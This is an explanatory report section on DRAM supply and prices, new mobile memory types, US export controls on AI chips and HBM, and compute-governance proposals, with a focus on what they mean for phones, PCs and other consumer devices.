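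Memory prices were still rising at the end of 2026, though more slowly. According to TrendForce, phone makers had 12 to 14 weeks of memory in stock by the third quarter, so high costs and weak sales were probably limiting production more than an immediate lack of chips was. Supply could be tighter in 2027. Megaobzor's *Samsung распродала всю память 2027 года выпуска* (2026) cites a report by the Korean news agency Yonhap that customers had already reserved 70% of Samsung's DRAM for 2027 and all of its HBM. Samsung's own phone division may have to compete for the remaining DRAM.

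On November 18, EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reported forecasts that DRAM prices would rise 5 to 10% in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8% in the second and 0 to 5% in each of the last two. These increases would leave prices 8 to 31% higher at the end of 2027 than at the end of 2026. Later that month, TrendForce said prices could level off in the second half of 2027 and fall from the first quarter of 2028. If server makers cut their orders sharply, the fall could begin in late 2027.

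Memory makers disagree with TrendForce's new forecast. Digitec's *Trendforce* reports that Micron expects a much tighter market in its 2027 and 2028 financial years than in 2026, and that SK Hynix expects demand to exceed supply until 2030. The article points out that such warnings help makers when they negotiate prices. TrendForce has less reason to exaggerate, but its 2025 forecast for LPDDR5X was badly wrong, and its new one depends on uncertain developments such as slower data-center construction after the US midterm elections.

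DRAM prices might not return to their old level even if they fall in 2028. TechRadar's *Ready for a return to 'pre-AI pricing' with RAM?* (2026) describes a GF Securities forecast in which DRAM peaks at $16 a gigabyte in 2027 and halves to $8 in 2028. That would still be more than three times the $1.60 to $2.40 implied by Counterpoint's earlier level. Prices would come close to that level only in GF Securities' most optimistic scenario for buyers, a 75% drop.

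### CXMT, a Chinese source of mobile memory

ChangXin Memory Technologies (CXMT) is China's largest DRAM maker and Chinese phone brands' main alternative to the three big suppliers. It began mass-producing LPDDR5X in 2025. *China's latest LPDDR6 memory breakthrough could be good news for phone buyers* (Mangalam, 2026) reported in August that CXMT was close to the final stages of developing LPDDR6, the next generation. Micron had begun sending LPDDR6 samples to customers in late 2025, so CXMT may be only about a year behind.

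CXMT adds supply, but it does not protect phone makers from world prices. TrendForce expected CXMT and SK Hynix to raise mobile memory prices faster than Samsung in the third quarter because they had been charging less. CXMT has also been developing HBM for Chinese AI chips. If it makes HBM in large volumes, its phone customers will face the same competition for wafers that Samsung's and Micron's do.

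### Faster mobile memory

New kinds of mobile memory could make models on phones much faster, but they all still need DRAM wafers. Micron says LPDDR6, the most conventional of them, performs more than 50% better than current memory, while ABI Research estimates 25 to 50% more bandwidth. ABI Research expects the first products in late 2026 at the earliest and wide use in flagship phones by 2028.

Samsung's LPDDR5X-PIM is a larger change. PIM stands for processing in memory. Small arithmetic units inside the memory chip do some of the computation, so fewer weights have to travel to the processor. Gear Live's *Samsung Put a Processor Inside Your Phone's RAM* (2026) describes the results Samsung presented at the Hot Chips conference in August. An AI accelerator for devices running Llama 3.1 8B generated 81.3 tokens a second with LPDDR5X-PIM and 27 with ordinary LPDDR5X.

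Samsung gives PIM's effective bandwidth as 614 gigabytes a second, eight times that of standard memory, but decode was only three times as fast. That would fit if about three quarters of the original time per token went to work that PIM speeds up eightfold. The whole task took 5.4 seconds instead of 12.3, which is 2.3 times as fast. These times match an answer of about 280 tokens plus two seconds of other work that PIM did not shorten, probably mostly prefill.

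A phone might not reach these speeds. At 4 bits per weight, the model takes up 4 gigabytes. A phone reads standard LPDDR5X over 64 wires at 77 gigabytes a second, which would allow at most 19 tokens a second. Samsung's ordinary system reached 27, so it probably had more memory wires than a phone or used a more compressed model. The model's outputs with PIM differed slightly from those with ordinary memory. Samsung says it is working on the discrepancy but has not disclosed its size.

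PIM fits the same package as ordinary LPDDR5X, so device makers would not need to redesign their circuit boards. But the arithmetic units take up die space, so each wafer probably yields fewer gigabytes. ABI Research, writing before Samsung's demonstration, doubted that phones would use PIM widely before 2030.

Wide mobile DRAM, like HBM, gets its bandwidth from more wires. Samsung's version targets about 200 gigabytes a second. For a 7-billion-parameter model at 4 bits, that would raise the limit from 22 tokens a second, with LPDDR5X at 77 gigabytes a second, to 57. Samsung has said the first products will arrive in 2028. *Low Latency Wide DRAM Adopts HBM’s Integrated Design To Enable On-Device AI* (Sohail, 2026) reports a rumor from an anonymous account on the Chinese social network Weibo that Xiaomi and Huawei will introduce a similar memory in the second half of 2027, with 1.5 times the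 performance and half the power use. The account does not specify what it is comparing the new memory with.

Mobile HBM would be faster still, at 400 to over 800 gigabytes a second according to ABI Research. (The firm's article prints gigabits, but its LPDDR5X figure is correct only in gigabytes.) ABI cites rumors that Apple and Huawei will launch it in 2027, but says the technology is extremely difficult to fit in a phone because of its height, power use and cost.

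| Memory | Bandwidth | Possible date in phones | HBM-style packaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR6 | 25 to 50% above LPDDR5X | late 2026 at the earliest | no |
| LPDDR5X-PIM | 614 GB/s, inside the memory | no date announced | no |
| Wide mobile DRAM | about 200 GB/s | 2027 (rumor) or 2028 (Samsung) | partly |
| Mobile HBM | 400 to over 800 GB/s | 2027 (rumor) | yes |

The last two would bring dense wiring and more advanced stacking into phones. Samsung and SK Hynix are developing ways to run the vertical connections beside the dies instead of through them, which would avoid one of HBM's hardest manufacturing steps. But phone makers would start to depend on specialized packaging as well as shared wafers, and regulators would have to decide whether such memory counts as controlled HBM.

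## US export controls applied to device chips and their memory

The United States restricts exports of AI chips and HBM under ECCN 3A090, an entry on the Commerce Control List, which catalogs goods that need a license for certain countries. Phone and laptop chips are well below the entry's limits, NVIDIA's Thor is 14% below the main limit, and the fastest gaming card exceeds that limit. Ordinary mobile memory is far below the limit for HBM. Since November 2026, however, a related rule has delayed phone chips that Chinese companies design, even though those chips are much too slow to fall under 3A090.

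### What ECCN 3A090 covers

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security created the export control entry in October 2022 to limit China's military use of AI. A year later, it replaced the original criteria for chips with two simpler paragraphs, a and b, according to the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023). The bureau had found that some chips the original criteria didn't cover could train AI models almost as well as the controlled chips.

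The main measure is total processing performance, or TPP:

**TPP = trillions of operations per second × bit length, summed over all processors on the chip**

A chip that performs 600 trillion 8-bit operations a second has a total processing performance (TPP) of 4,800, as does one that performs 300 trillion 16-bit operations a second. The definition in the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Due Diligence Measures for Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) specifies dense rates and uses the highest figure the manufacturer advertises. If a chip supports several number formats, the one with the highest TPP counts. If the two numbers in a multiplication have different bit lengths, the longer one counts, so storing weights in 4 bits doesn't lower the TPP of a chip that multiplies them by 16-bit values.

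The second measure, performance density, is TPP divided by the chip's logic die area in square millimeters, counting only dies with the non-planar transistors typical of 16-nanometer and newer processes. Without this measure, a data center could avoid the TPP limit by buying many small, efficient chips.

| Paragraph | TPP | Performance density |
|---|---|---|
| a | 4,800 or more | any |
| a | 1,600 or more | 5.92 or more |
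| b | 2,400 to under 4,800 | 1.6 to under 5.92 |
| b | 1,600 or more | 3.2 to under 5.92 |

A note to the entry exempts most consumer products. Paragraphs a and b apply to a chip not designed or marketed for data centers only if the chip's TPP is 4,800 or more. Another note extends the exemption to computers that contain such chips. A consumer chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more may still qualify for the Notified Advanced Computing license exception, which requires exporters to notify the bureau before shipping to China.

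These thresholds appear to be unchanged as of December 2026. The latest amendment took effect on November 19, and the law firm Morrison Foerster's summary, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), lists no change to them. The amendment did change where chips need a license. The 2025 text required a license for paragraph a chips in every country, under the Biden administration's AI Diffusion Rule, which the government never enforced. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) says the amendment formally rescinds that rule and replaces the worldwide requirement with narrower ones. China and several dozen other countries remain on the list of places where these chips need a license. Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil have joined it, with an exemption for US companies operating in those five.

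### Phones, PCs, cars and gaming cards

The table applies the formula to devices, using manufacturers' advertised rates. NVIDIA advertises sparse 4-bit figures for its gaming cards and the GB10, so the table uses half of each figure. The H200 is included for comparison.

| Chip | Dense rate (trillion operations/s) | TPP | Under paragraphs a and b |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phone NPU | 35 at 8 bits | 280 | free |
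| NPU that meets Microsoft's AI PC standard | 40 at 8 bits | 320 | free |
| Intel Panther Lake laptop chip, all processors | 180 at 8 bits | 1,440 | free |
| NVIDIA GB10 (128 GB desktop) | 500 at 4 bits | 2,000 | free if not for data centers |
| NVIDIA RTX 5070 Ti | 703 at 4 bits | 2,812 | free if not for data centers |
| NVIDIA Thor, robot module | 1,035 at 4 bits | 4,140 | free if not for data centers |
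| NVIDIA RTX 5090 D | 1,188 at 4 bits | 4,750 | free if not for data centers |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 | 1,676 at 4 bits | 6,704 | controlled |
| NVIDIA H200 | 1,979 at 8 bits | 15,832 | controlled |

The phone's figure covers only the NPU, but the rule counts the whole chip. If the graphics processor performs 5 trillion 16-bit operations a second, it adds 80, for a total of 360. On a die of 110 square millimeters, that gives a performance density of 3.3, which meets the density threshold in paragraph b. Phone chips can therefore match the performance density of some controlled accelerators, but they are uncontrolled because their total performance is low. This chip's total would have to be 13 times as high to reach 4,800.

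The difference between the NPU and the whole chip is larger in laptops. Panther Lake's NPU provides only 50 of the 180 TOPS that Intel advertises, so its TPP alone would be 400. The graphics processor provides most of the rest and brings the whole chip's TPP close to 1,600. Exceeding 1,600 would not matter for a laptop chip, however, because the exemption for products outside data centers applies up to a TPP of 4,800.

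The GB10 and Thor depend on that exemption. If NVIDIA marketed them for data centers, paragraph b would cover the GB10 as long as its logic dies measured 625 square millimeters or less in total, and it would cover Thor at any realistic die size. Even at about 858 square millimeters, the largest die that current lithography machines can print, Thor's performance density would be 4.8, three times the minimum that applies at its TPP.

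The exemption depends on how NVIDIA designs and markets a chip, so a buyer could in principle install many Thor modules in a server room. They would be an awkward substitute for data-center accelerators, because matching the memory bandwidth of one H200 would take 18 modules. A successor to Thor with 16% more arithmetic performance would lose the exemption, even if NVIDIA sold it only for cars and robots.

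XPeng's Turing, a Chinese car chip, may already be over the limit. Its TPP is 6,000 if the 750 TOPS usually quoted for it are dense 8-bit operations, 3,000 if they are sparse 8-bit or dense 4-bit operations, and 1,500 if they are sparse 4-bit operations. The limit applies to each chip separately, so using three in one car doesn't triple the figure.

NVIDIA designed the RTX 5090 D for China, and its TPP is just 50 below the limit. The standard RTX 5090 is over the limit by about 40%, even though NVIDIA sells it for games. A gaming PC that contains one is also controlled, because a companion entry, ECCN 4A090, covers computers with controlled chips.

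### What TPP leaves out

TPP doesn't account for memory bandwidth. NVIDIA used this gap when it designed the H20 for the Chinese market. The H20 performs 296 trillion dense 8-bit operations a second, for a TPP of 2,368, slightly below the 2,400 threshold. It reads its HBM at 4 terabytes a second, 15 times Thor's bandwidth. The H20 is therefore far better at decode, even though Thor counts as the more powerful chip under the published thresholds.

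In April 2025 the US government told NVIDIA by letter that it needed a license to sell the H20 to China, citing the chip's memory and interconnect bandwidth. The government did not change the thresholds in 3A090. A memory bandwidth limit at the H20's level would probably not affect device chips, since even the RTX 5090 has less than half the H20's memory bandwidth.

### CPUs with built-in AI arithmetic

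It is unclear whether the entry covers CPUs. A note gives a non-exhaustive list of the kinds of chip included, such as graphics processors, neural processors and co-processors. CPUs are not on the list, but the paragraphs apply to any chip with "one or more digital processing units".

Newer server CPUs have matrix-multiplication units in every core. Each core in Intel's recent Xeon processors can perform 2,048 operations on 8-bit numbers per clock cycle. With 128 cores at 2 gigahertz, that makes 524 trillion operations a second and a total processing performance (TPP) of about 4,200. At 2.3 gigahertz, the same CPU would pass 4,800.

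The small increase in clock speed would make these CPUs harder to export. Intel designs them for data centers, so the consumer exemption doesn't apply. A CPU with total processing performance below 4,800 and enough die area to keep its performance density under 5.92 would fall under paragraph b, and the exporter could use the notification exception. Going above 4,800 would move it to paragraph a, where that exception covers only products not designed for data centers.

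The argument for controlling such CPUs is that they can run AI models whatever their makers call them, so a Chinese company could buy them as ordinary servers and use them for inference. The argument against is that businesses use CPUs for everything from payroll to web pages, so a license requirement would disrupt a lot of trade unrelated to AI. TPP also overstates how well CPUs can run language models, because they read memory at under a terabyte a second, much more slowly than an H200, and often lower their clock speed during heavy matrix arithmetic. A separate test that included memory bandwidth would distinguish CPUs from accelerators better than TPP does.

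The question hardly matters for personal devices, because the CPU contributes only about 10 of Panther Lake's 180 TOPS and laptop CPUs are not data-center products.

### The limit for memory

Paragraph c of the entry controls high-bandwidth memory (HBM) that has not yet been packaged with a processor. The bureau added it in December 2024, in *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024), on the grounds that advanced AI models need HBM's capacity and bandwidth. The control applies to exports to Macau and to countries under a US arms embargo, including China. Samsung and SK Hynix make most of their HBM in South Korea, but the United States claims authority over certain foreign products made with American technology or tools.

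The test is memory bandwidth density:

**density = bandwidth in gigabytes per second ÷ area of the package or stack in square millimeters**

The controls cover any DRAM above the limit of 2, regardless of its name or JEDEC's standards, so a manufacturer can't avoid them by calling its product LPDDR.

The next table gives the estimated density of the memory types discussed earlier. The estimates for mobile memory assume a package of 14 by 12.4 millimeters, a common size for LPDDR5X mounted on top of a phone processor. The last column gives the area below which each type would exceed the limit, which does not depend on the assumed package size.

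| Memory | Bandwidth (GB/s) | Assumed area (mm²) | Density | Controlled if smaller than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LPDDR5X in a phone | 68 | 174 | 0.4 | 34 mm² |
| One GDDR7 chip in an RTX 5090 | 112 | 168 | 0.7 | 56 mm² |
| Wide mobile DRAM | 200 | 174 | 1.1 | 100 mm² |
| Mobile HBM, low estimate | 400 | 174 | 2.3 | 200 mm² |
| Mobile HBM, high estimate | 800 | 174 | 4.6 | 400 mm² |
| One HBM3E stack in an H200 | 800 | 121 | 6.6 | 400 mm² |

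LPDDR5X would need five times its present bandwidth in the same package to reach the export-control limit on bandwidth density, which is bandwidth per unit of package area. LPDDR6, with 25 to 50% more bandwidth, would also be far below the limit, as is the GDDR7 in gaming cards. Machines with 128 gigabytes of unified memory get their higher bandwidth by using more packages, which also adds area, so their density is about the same.

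Wide mobile DRAM is closer to the export-control limit. It would not be controlled in a package of ordinary size, but it would be in one smaller than 100 square millimeters. Mobile HBM would probably be controlled. At the low end of its expected bandwidth, a manufacturer could bring it under the limit by using a package slightly larger than 200 square millimeters, but space is scarce in a phone.

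Samsung's LPDDR5X-PIM is harder to classify because its bandwidth is 614 gigabytes a second inside the memory but about 77 to the phone's processor. The internal figure gives a density of 3.5, and the external figure gives 0.4. The definition refers to the bandwidth "of the packaged device", which suggests the external figure, but it doesn't address memory that computes. Paragraphs a and b include in-memory processors, but this one's TPP would be only about 10 if it performs two operations on each 8-bit weight it reads, since 614 gigabytes a second would then support 1.2 trillion operations a second.

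Paragraph c also excludes memory that shares a package with a processor, if processing is the package's main function. An American company would therefore not need a license under paragraph c to sell finished phones in China with mobile HBM built into the processor package. If a Chinese phone maker wanted to buy the same memory separately, its supplier would need a license. The phone maker could avoid this requirement by choosing wide DRAM below the limit or buying from a Chinese manufacturer.

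### The foundry rule and Chinese phone chips

Most chip designers hire a foundry, such as Taiwan's TSMC, to manufacture their chips. Under US export controls, the designer's identity can matter more than the chip's speed. In January 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security introduced a rule that makes foundries and packaging companies treat nearly every advanced logic chip as a controlled data-center chip until someone shows otherwise. This presumption covers chips made with 16- or 14-nanometer or newer processes, including practically all modern phone processors.

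The bureau adopted the new rule because customers could lie about what a chip does. Contracts may prevent a foundry from analyzing a customer's design files, and a chip's performance is hard to determine even with the files. A customer could also order a modest chip and have another company package it into something more powerful. The bureau had earlier advised foundries to be suspicious of products with HBM and more than 50 billion transistors, but it found that chips with fewer transistors could exceed the limits in 3A090. A foundry knows which process it uses and can estimate the number of transistors, so the rule relies on those two facts.

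The 2025 rule gave companies three ways to overcome the presumption. The first was a statement of the chip's performance from a designer approved by the bureau. The bureau's initial list had 33 approved designers, including Apple, Qualcomm, MediaTek, NVIDIA and Tesla. Companies headquartered in China can't join the list. Designers in Taiwan and many allied countries could use a temporary "authorized" status while they applied.

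The other two ways depended on a transistor count. Either the foundry packaged the chip itself outside China or an approved packaging company did, and whichever company packaged it certified that the finished product had fewer than 30 billion transistors. For products without HBM, the limit was due to rise to 35 billion in 2027 and 40 billion in 2029. The foundry gets a quick estimate by multiplying the die's area by the number of transistors its process can fit in each square millimeter.

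This let most Chinese phone chips through. TSMC's 3-nanometer process fits roughly 200 million transistors in a square millimeter, so 30 billion transistors take up about 150 square millimeters. Xiaomi's first 3-nanometer phone chip, the Xring O1, measures 109 square millimeters, so it has an estimated 22 billion transistors. Car chips are often larger. NIO says its NX9031 has over 50 billion transistors, which is too many to qualify under either route, even though the chip has no HBM.

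The November 2026 amendment, *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), narrowed these routes. The Vanguard USA's *TSMC Reportedly Holds Shipments Under New BIS Chip Rule* (2026) says that designers based in China or other countries in the affected groups, or with parent companies there, can no longer overcome the presumption unless they have approved or authorized status. A Chinese phone chip with 22 billion transistors now needs a license. The change also affects some US partners. Holland & Knight notes that Israeli designers can't qualify as authorized, so those without approval face immediate disruption.

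Within days, TSMC and Samsung had paused some shipments to Chinese customers, including chips for consumer electronics, while they applied for licenses, according to a Financial Times report cited in Asianet Newsable's *TSMC, Samsung Reportedly Suspend Some Chip Deliveries To Chinese Customers*. TSMC manufactures phone processors for Xiaomi, Oppo and Vivo. Xiaomi had announced its newest processor, the Xring O3, in August and planned to use TSMC's 3-nanometer process, according to Domain-b's *Xiaomi launches new Xring chip, deepening push into in-house processors* (2026).

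An industry source told the Financial Times that the government would probably approve licenses for phone chips, but the process could delay production considerably. Approval may depend on officials' discretion. Under the licensing policy published in January 2026, the bureau by default denies applications to send controlled chips to China from abroad, which would include chips shipped from Taiwan.

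The presumption had applied to all chips made with these processes since January 2025. The amendment's new effect is that many designers lost the transistor-count routes. Tom's Hardware's *TSMC reportedly pauses shipments to Chinese designers* therefore overstates the change when it describes the amendment as extending export controls from AI chips to all chips made with these processes. The article also quotes a source from Nikkei Asia's reporting, who confirms that the effects reach smartphone processors and autonomous driving and expects delays for startups in several Asian countries.

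As a result, whether a chip needs a license depends little on its computing power. Xiaomi may have to wait for a license to receive a phone chip with a TPP of a few hundred, while 3A090 does not require NVIDIA to get a license to sell Thor, with a TPP of 4,140, to Chinese carmakers. Xiaomi can still buy phone chips from Qualcomm and MediaTek, which are both approved designers. The rule therefore affects China's chip designers more than it limits the number of Chinese phones that can run AI models.

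Switching to a Chinese foundry would be difficult. SMIC, the largest, is short of capacity, Asianet Newsable reports. The Straits Times' *TSMC tightens China AI chip curbs* (2026) says the designers affected will mostly be limited to TSMC's 28- and 40-nanometer processes unless they get licenses. Those processes are more than a decade old, and a phone processor made with them would be much slower and use far more power.

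### Controls on chipmaking tools

The United States also restricts the machines that China needs to make its own chips and memory. It introduced these controls in October 2022 and expanded them in 2023 and 2024. The December 2024 rule added more types of equipment and extended US authority to certain tools that foreign companies make with American technology or components. It also redefined advanced DRAM, and that definition determines which memory factories the controls affect.

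The tool controls affect device memory, which paragraph c does not cover. Samsung can sell LPDDR5X to a Chinese phone maker without an HBM license, but the Chinese manufacturer CXMT needs advanced equipment to make the same kind of memory. Because LPDDR and HBM share manufacturing capacity, limiting China's HBM production probably also limits how much more phone memory it can make. During a worldwide shortage, this raises memory prices for Chinese phone makers and perhaps for others.

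The bureau says it designed the controls to affect advanced production without significantly disrupting global commercial supply chains. This shared capacity makes that difficult in memory. The controls take longer to have an effect than a ban on sales because factories can keep using equipment they already own, although they may struggle to expand or move to newer processes.

### New licensing rules for data-center chips

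In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) eased the policy on some of the chips that 3A090 controls. It allows case-by-case review of applications to export NVIDIA's H200 and similar or weaker chips to China. The bureau had previously reviewed these applications with a presumption of denial. A chip qualifies if its TPP is under 21,000 and its memory bandwidth is under 6,500 gigabytes a second. The H200 meets both limits, with a TPP of 15,832 and a bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second.

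Under the conditions, the chip must already be on sale in the United States, and exports to China must not delay American orders or take foundry capacity from them. Total shipments to China and Macau can't exceed half the number shipped to US customers. An independent American laboratory must test samples, and the Chinese buyer must screen its own customers and prevent unauthorized remote use.

The rule left the Control List unchanged. The H200 still needs a license, the TPP thresholds are the same, and separate stacks of HBM are still controlled. A Chinese company might therefore be able to buy HBM as part of an H200 but not separately for a chip of its own design. The rule changed nothing for phones and laptops, which already didn't need licenses. The RTX 5090 meets the technical limits, but the easier review covers only exports from the United States, so it wouldn't apply to cards shipped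 directly from factories in Asia.

The November amendment tightened the rules on renting controlled chips in other countries, which Chinese companies had been able to do instead of importing them. Exporters now need a license if they know that a data center will use the chips to provide more than 12 million TPP of computing, equivalent to about 760 H200s, to companies with headquarters in China or other embargoed countries. Morrison Foerster notes that the limit applies to the combined computing of linked data centers, so an operator can't avoid it by dividing the chips among them.

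About 2,900 Thor modules would have the same total TPP, but the new license requirement covers only chips and computers already controlled under 3A090 and related entries. Thor is exempt from those entries as long as NVIDIA doesn't design or market it for data centers. If Tesla or another carmaker rented out parked cars for inference, the cars' chips would also be outside the requirement unless they reached a TPP of 4,800 or the company marketed them for data centers.

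## Proposals to govern AI through computing power and what they reach on devices

Compute governance means regulating AI through the chips and data centers it needs. Its main instruments can apply to a phone's or PC's model while a developer is training it in a data center, but they don't detect the model or record what it does once it is on the device. Rules that apply to the product give regulators more control. For example, a regulator can keep an AI feature off new iPhones even though it can't see how people use their phones.

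### Why data-center chips are easier to govern

*Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) is the standard statement of the idea. It argues that governments can control computing power more easily than data, algorithms or trained models, for four reasons. Large AI systems are detectable because they need thousands of specialized chips and a lot of electricity. Chips are excludable because a seller can withhold a physical object, while anyone can copy a file. Computing power is quantifiable, so a regulator can set a limit and check compliance. The supply chain is also concentrated, since TSMC makes most of the advanced chips, using lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces.

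Sastry and colleagues deliberately leave consumer hardware out of their proposals. They argue that controls on ordinary computers would threaten privacy, burden the economy and give the government too much power. Such controls would also cover far more chips than necessary, since they estimate that data-center AI chips made up less than 1% of the most advanced chips produced in 2022. They expected phones to do a lot of inference, but not with the most powerful models.

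They acknowledge that, with this choice, compute governance can't reliably reach the hardware that runs a few copies of a small model. Running a model takes far less computing than training it, and developers can compress or distill a model until it fits on a phone. They call this hardware "ungovernable" computing and expect it to support more risky capabilities over time. They propose using the large, governable systems to build defenses first.

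Phones lack most of the four properties. A phone draws a few watts when running a model, about as much as when running a game, so nobody can detect the model from outside. Billions of people already own phones, so denying access to them is impractical. A regulator can measure a phone chip's speed but not how much of it the owner uses for AI. The exception is the concentrated supply chain, since TSMC and three memory makers dominate phone hardware too. The US foundry rule uses that concentration to delay Chinese phone chips. Controlling manufacturing affects who can get a phone, but it doesn't help regulators find out which models people run on it.

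### Training-compute thresholds

The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, and gives its developer extra duties. California's SB 53, in effect since January 2026, sets its threshold at 10²⁶ and counts later fine-tuning toward it. Developers of models above the threshold must publish safety information and report serious incidents. According to Kasanmascheff's *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, a revised draft of a federal bill, the FRONTIER Act, would set a national minimum and generally leave equally protective state laws in place.

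A common estimate of the computing that training takes is:

**training operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens**

Training a 3-billion-parameter phone model on 15 trillion tokens would take 2.7 × 10²³ operations, about a 37th of the EU threshold and a 370th of California's. Even gpt-oss-120b, the best single local model in the Stanford test, is below both thresholds. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, put its training at about 5 × 10²⁴ operations.

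Distillation widens this gap because a large teacher model may exceed the threshold while the small model that learns from it does not. Under the EU Act's preamble, computing used to generate synthetic training data counts toward the threshold. But if a teacher with 100 billion active parameters generated a trillion tokens for the phone model, that would add only 2 × 10²³ operations, and the total would still be a 21st of the threshold. The law therefore covers Google's work on a large Gemini model but not necessarily the small model that Apple distills from it.

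Thresholds also don't cover computation after training. *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) compared the EU, British and former US thresholds and found that none creates a duty tied to inference. A model can often do better by reasoning for longer or trying several times. In Ansari's illustration, a capability that would otherwise take 10²⁶ training operations might take only 10²⁴ if the model does more work per answer. Phones are too slow to gain much this way, but a desktop could work on a problem overnight.

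A definition based on capability would include more local models. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) defines frontier AI as models and systems that are no more than a year behind the best on a broad set of tests. If the best models for gaming cards trail by 6 to 12 months, some of them would qualify, regardless of how much computing power was used to train them. Such a definition is harder to apply, because a model's status depends on the choice of tests and changes as its competitors improve. It would still place the duties on developers. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) criticizes current thresholds for not addressing who may obtain a capability once it exists.

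### Customer checks by cloud providers

Sastry and colleagues discuss requiring companies that rent out large amounts of computing to verify their customers' identities, as banks must. The companies could use information they already have, such as how many chips a customer rents, for how long, and how the chips are connected. A 2023 US executive order, since revoked, proposed checks on foreign customers who rented enough computing to train a model with 10²⁶ operations. That much computing cost at least $100 million at the time, so the checks would not have applied to consumers.

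Inference is harder to check than training, even in the cloud. Ansari points out that requests are small and very numerous, and often come from software rather than a person. Monitoring them also intrudes more on privacy than monitoring a training run. A cloud provider can still keep logs, refuse a request or close an account, but no provider is involved when a model runs on the user's own laptop.

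The tax on AI tokens proposed in *Position* (2026) has the same gap. Cloud providers would help audit the companies that owe the tax, but a company could avoid it by running an open-weight model on its own machines. The paper recommends research into hardware-level monitoring, which might work in a company's server room but would be far more intrusive on employees' phones.

Ansari rated 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict inference and found that 15 already have commercial technology behind them. The ratings apply to large commercial providers, and Ansari treats consumer hardware as a gap in their coverage. Fine-tuning can remove the safeguards inside a model, leaving only those that the platform applies from outside, and a model on a personal computer may have no such platform. The Remote Access Security Act, which the House has passed, would also apply only to the cloud. Kasanmascheff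 reports that it would let the Commerce Department license remote access to controlled equipment.

### Chip registries and location checks

Sastry and colleagues also examine an international registry that would record who owns each data-center AI chip. Congress is considering a narrower measure, the Chip Security Act, to detect chips that smugglers divert to China. The House Foreign Affairs Committee approved it 42 to 0 in March 2026, according to ZDNet Korea's *칩 보안법, 美하원 외교위 통과...엔비디아·AMD에 '밀수방지' 의무화*. On December 3 the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee agreed to attach it to the annual defense bill. Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales* describes this as the last approval it needed from congressional leaders. Congress still has to pass the defense bill, as it has every year for half a century.

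Under the committee's text of the Chip Security Act, quoted in Rehman's *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* (2026), the Commerce Department would have a year from enactment to require a "chip security mechanism" for covered chips that companies export or move within a foreign country. The department could choose periodic inspections, location signals or another method. Rehman objects that owners could hide chips before a scheduled inspection. Chipmakers would also have to report credible information about diversion, according to Asianet Newsable's *US House panel passes Chip Security Act to curb semiconductor smuggling*.

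The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which NVIDIA belongs, called the bill's location-tracking requirements untested and possibly infeasible. But Representative Bill Foster, a cosponsor, said NVIDIA's representatives had privately told him they could meet them, according to Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026).

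The bill as introduced in 2025 covered chips and computers under ECCN 3A090 and related entries. If the final text does the same, it will exclude phones, ordinary laptops and NVIDIA's Thor, but it could include exported RTX 5090 gaming cards. Even a card that reports its location would not reveal which AI model it runs. Lawmakers don't appear to want the bill to do more. Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reports that Brian Mast, who sponsors a companion bill on chip exports, said he would have no business interfering if the chips were only for video games.

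More ambitious mechanisms built into chips could help determine whether a chip is training a model or running one. Ansari's earlier paper, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), notes that most such mechanisms target training. They would need substantial changes to govern inference, even in data centers.

### A treaty limit on chip clusters

Scher and colleagues work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which considers superintelligent AI a threat to human survival. Under their draft treaty of November 2025, the United States and China would lead a worldwide halt to the development of superintelligent AI. The treaty would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations and require approval for those above 10²². It would have prohibited the training of gpt-oss-120b, and training the 3-billion-parameter phone model would need inspectors' consent. The treaty would therefore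 cover the training of small models that fall below the EU and Californian thresholds.

Countries would also have to put every cluster with more capacity than 16 NVIDIA H100s in a declared facility open to inspection. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, and Scher and colleagues chose this threshold partly to spare hobbyists. They estimate that a cluster of that size would take about a week to perform 10²² operations and two years to perform 10²⁴.

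A cluster exceeds the limit if its chips have a combined TPP above 253,184 or more than 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory. Chips count as a cluster if they are in the same place, have connections between machines faster than 25 gigabits a second, or are networked to work together. The table applies both limits to personal devices and counts all of their shared memory as accelerator memory, though the draft doesn't specify whether it should be counted this way.

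| Device | TPP | Memory | Number that exceeds the computing limit | Number that exceeds the memory limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phone | 360 | 12 GB | 704 | 107 |
| NVIDIA GB10 desktop | 2,000 | 128 GB | 127 | 11 |
| NVIDIA RTX 5090 card | 6,704 | 32 GB | 38 | 41 |
| Tesla with AI4 | unclear | 32 GB | unclear | 41 |
| NVIDIA H100 | 15,824 | 80 GB | 17 | 17 |

Eleven GB10 desktops in one office would exceed the memory limit, though their combined computing power would equal only 1.4 H100s. Three Mac Studios with 512 gigabytes of memory each would also exceed it. Scher and colleagues included the memory limit to prevent illegal training across many small clusters, but it would also affect small businesses that run large open-weight models.

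The draft also lists NPUs among AI chips, so under a literal reading, an office whose workers carry 107 recent phones would break the rule. Scher and colleagues clearly don't intend this, and they leave the exact definition of an AI chip to an annex. Tesla's parked-car proposal would be harder to exempt. If Tesla networked its cars to serve other people's requests, 41 of them could form a covered cluster, and it could hardly keep them all in a declared facility. The draft allows exceptions for training self-driving systems but doesn't mention this use.

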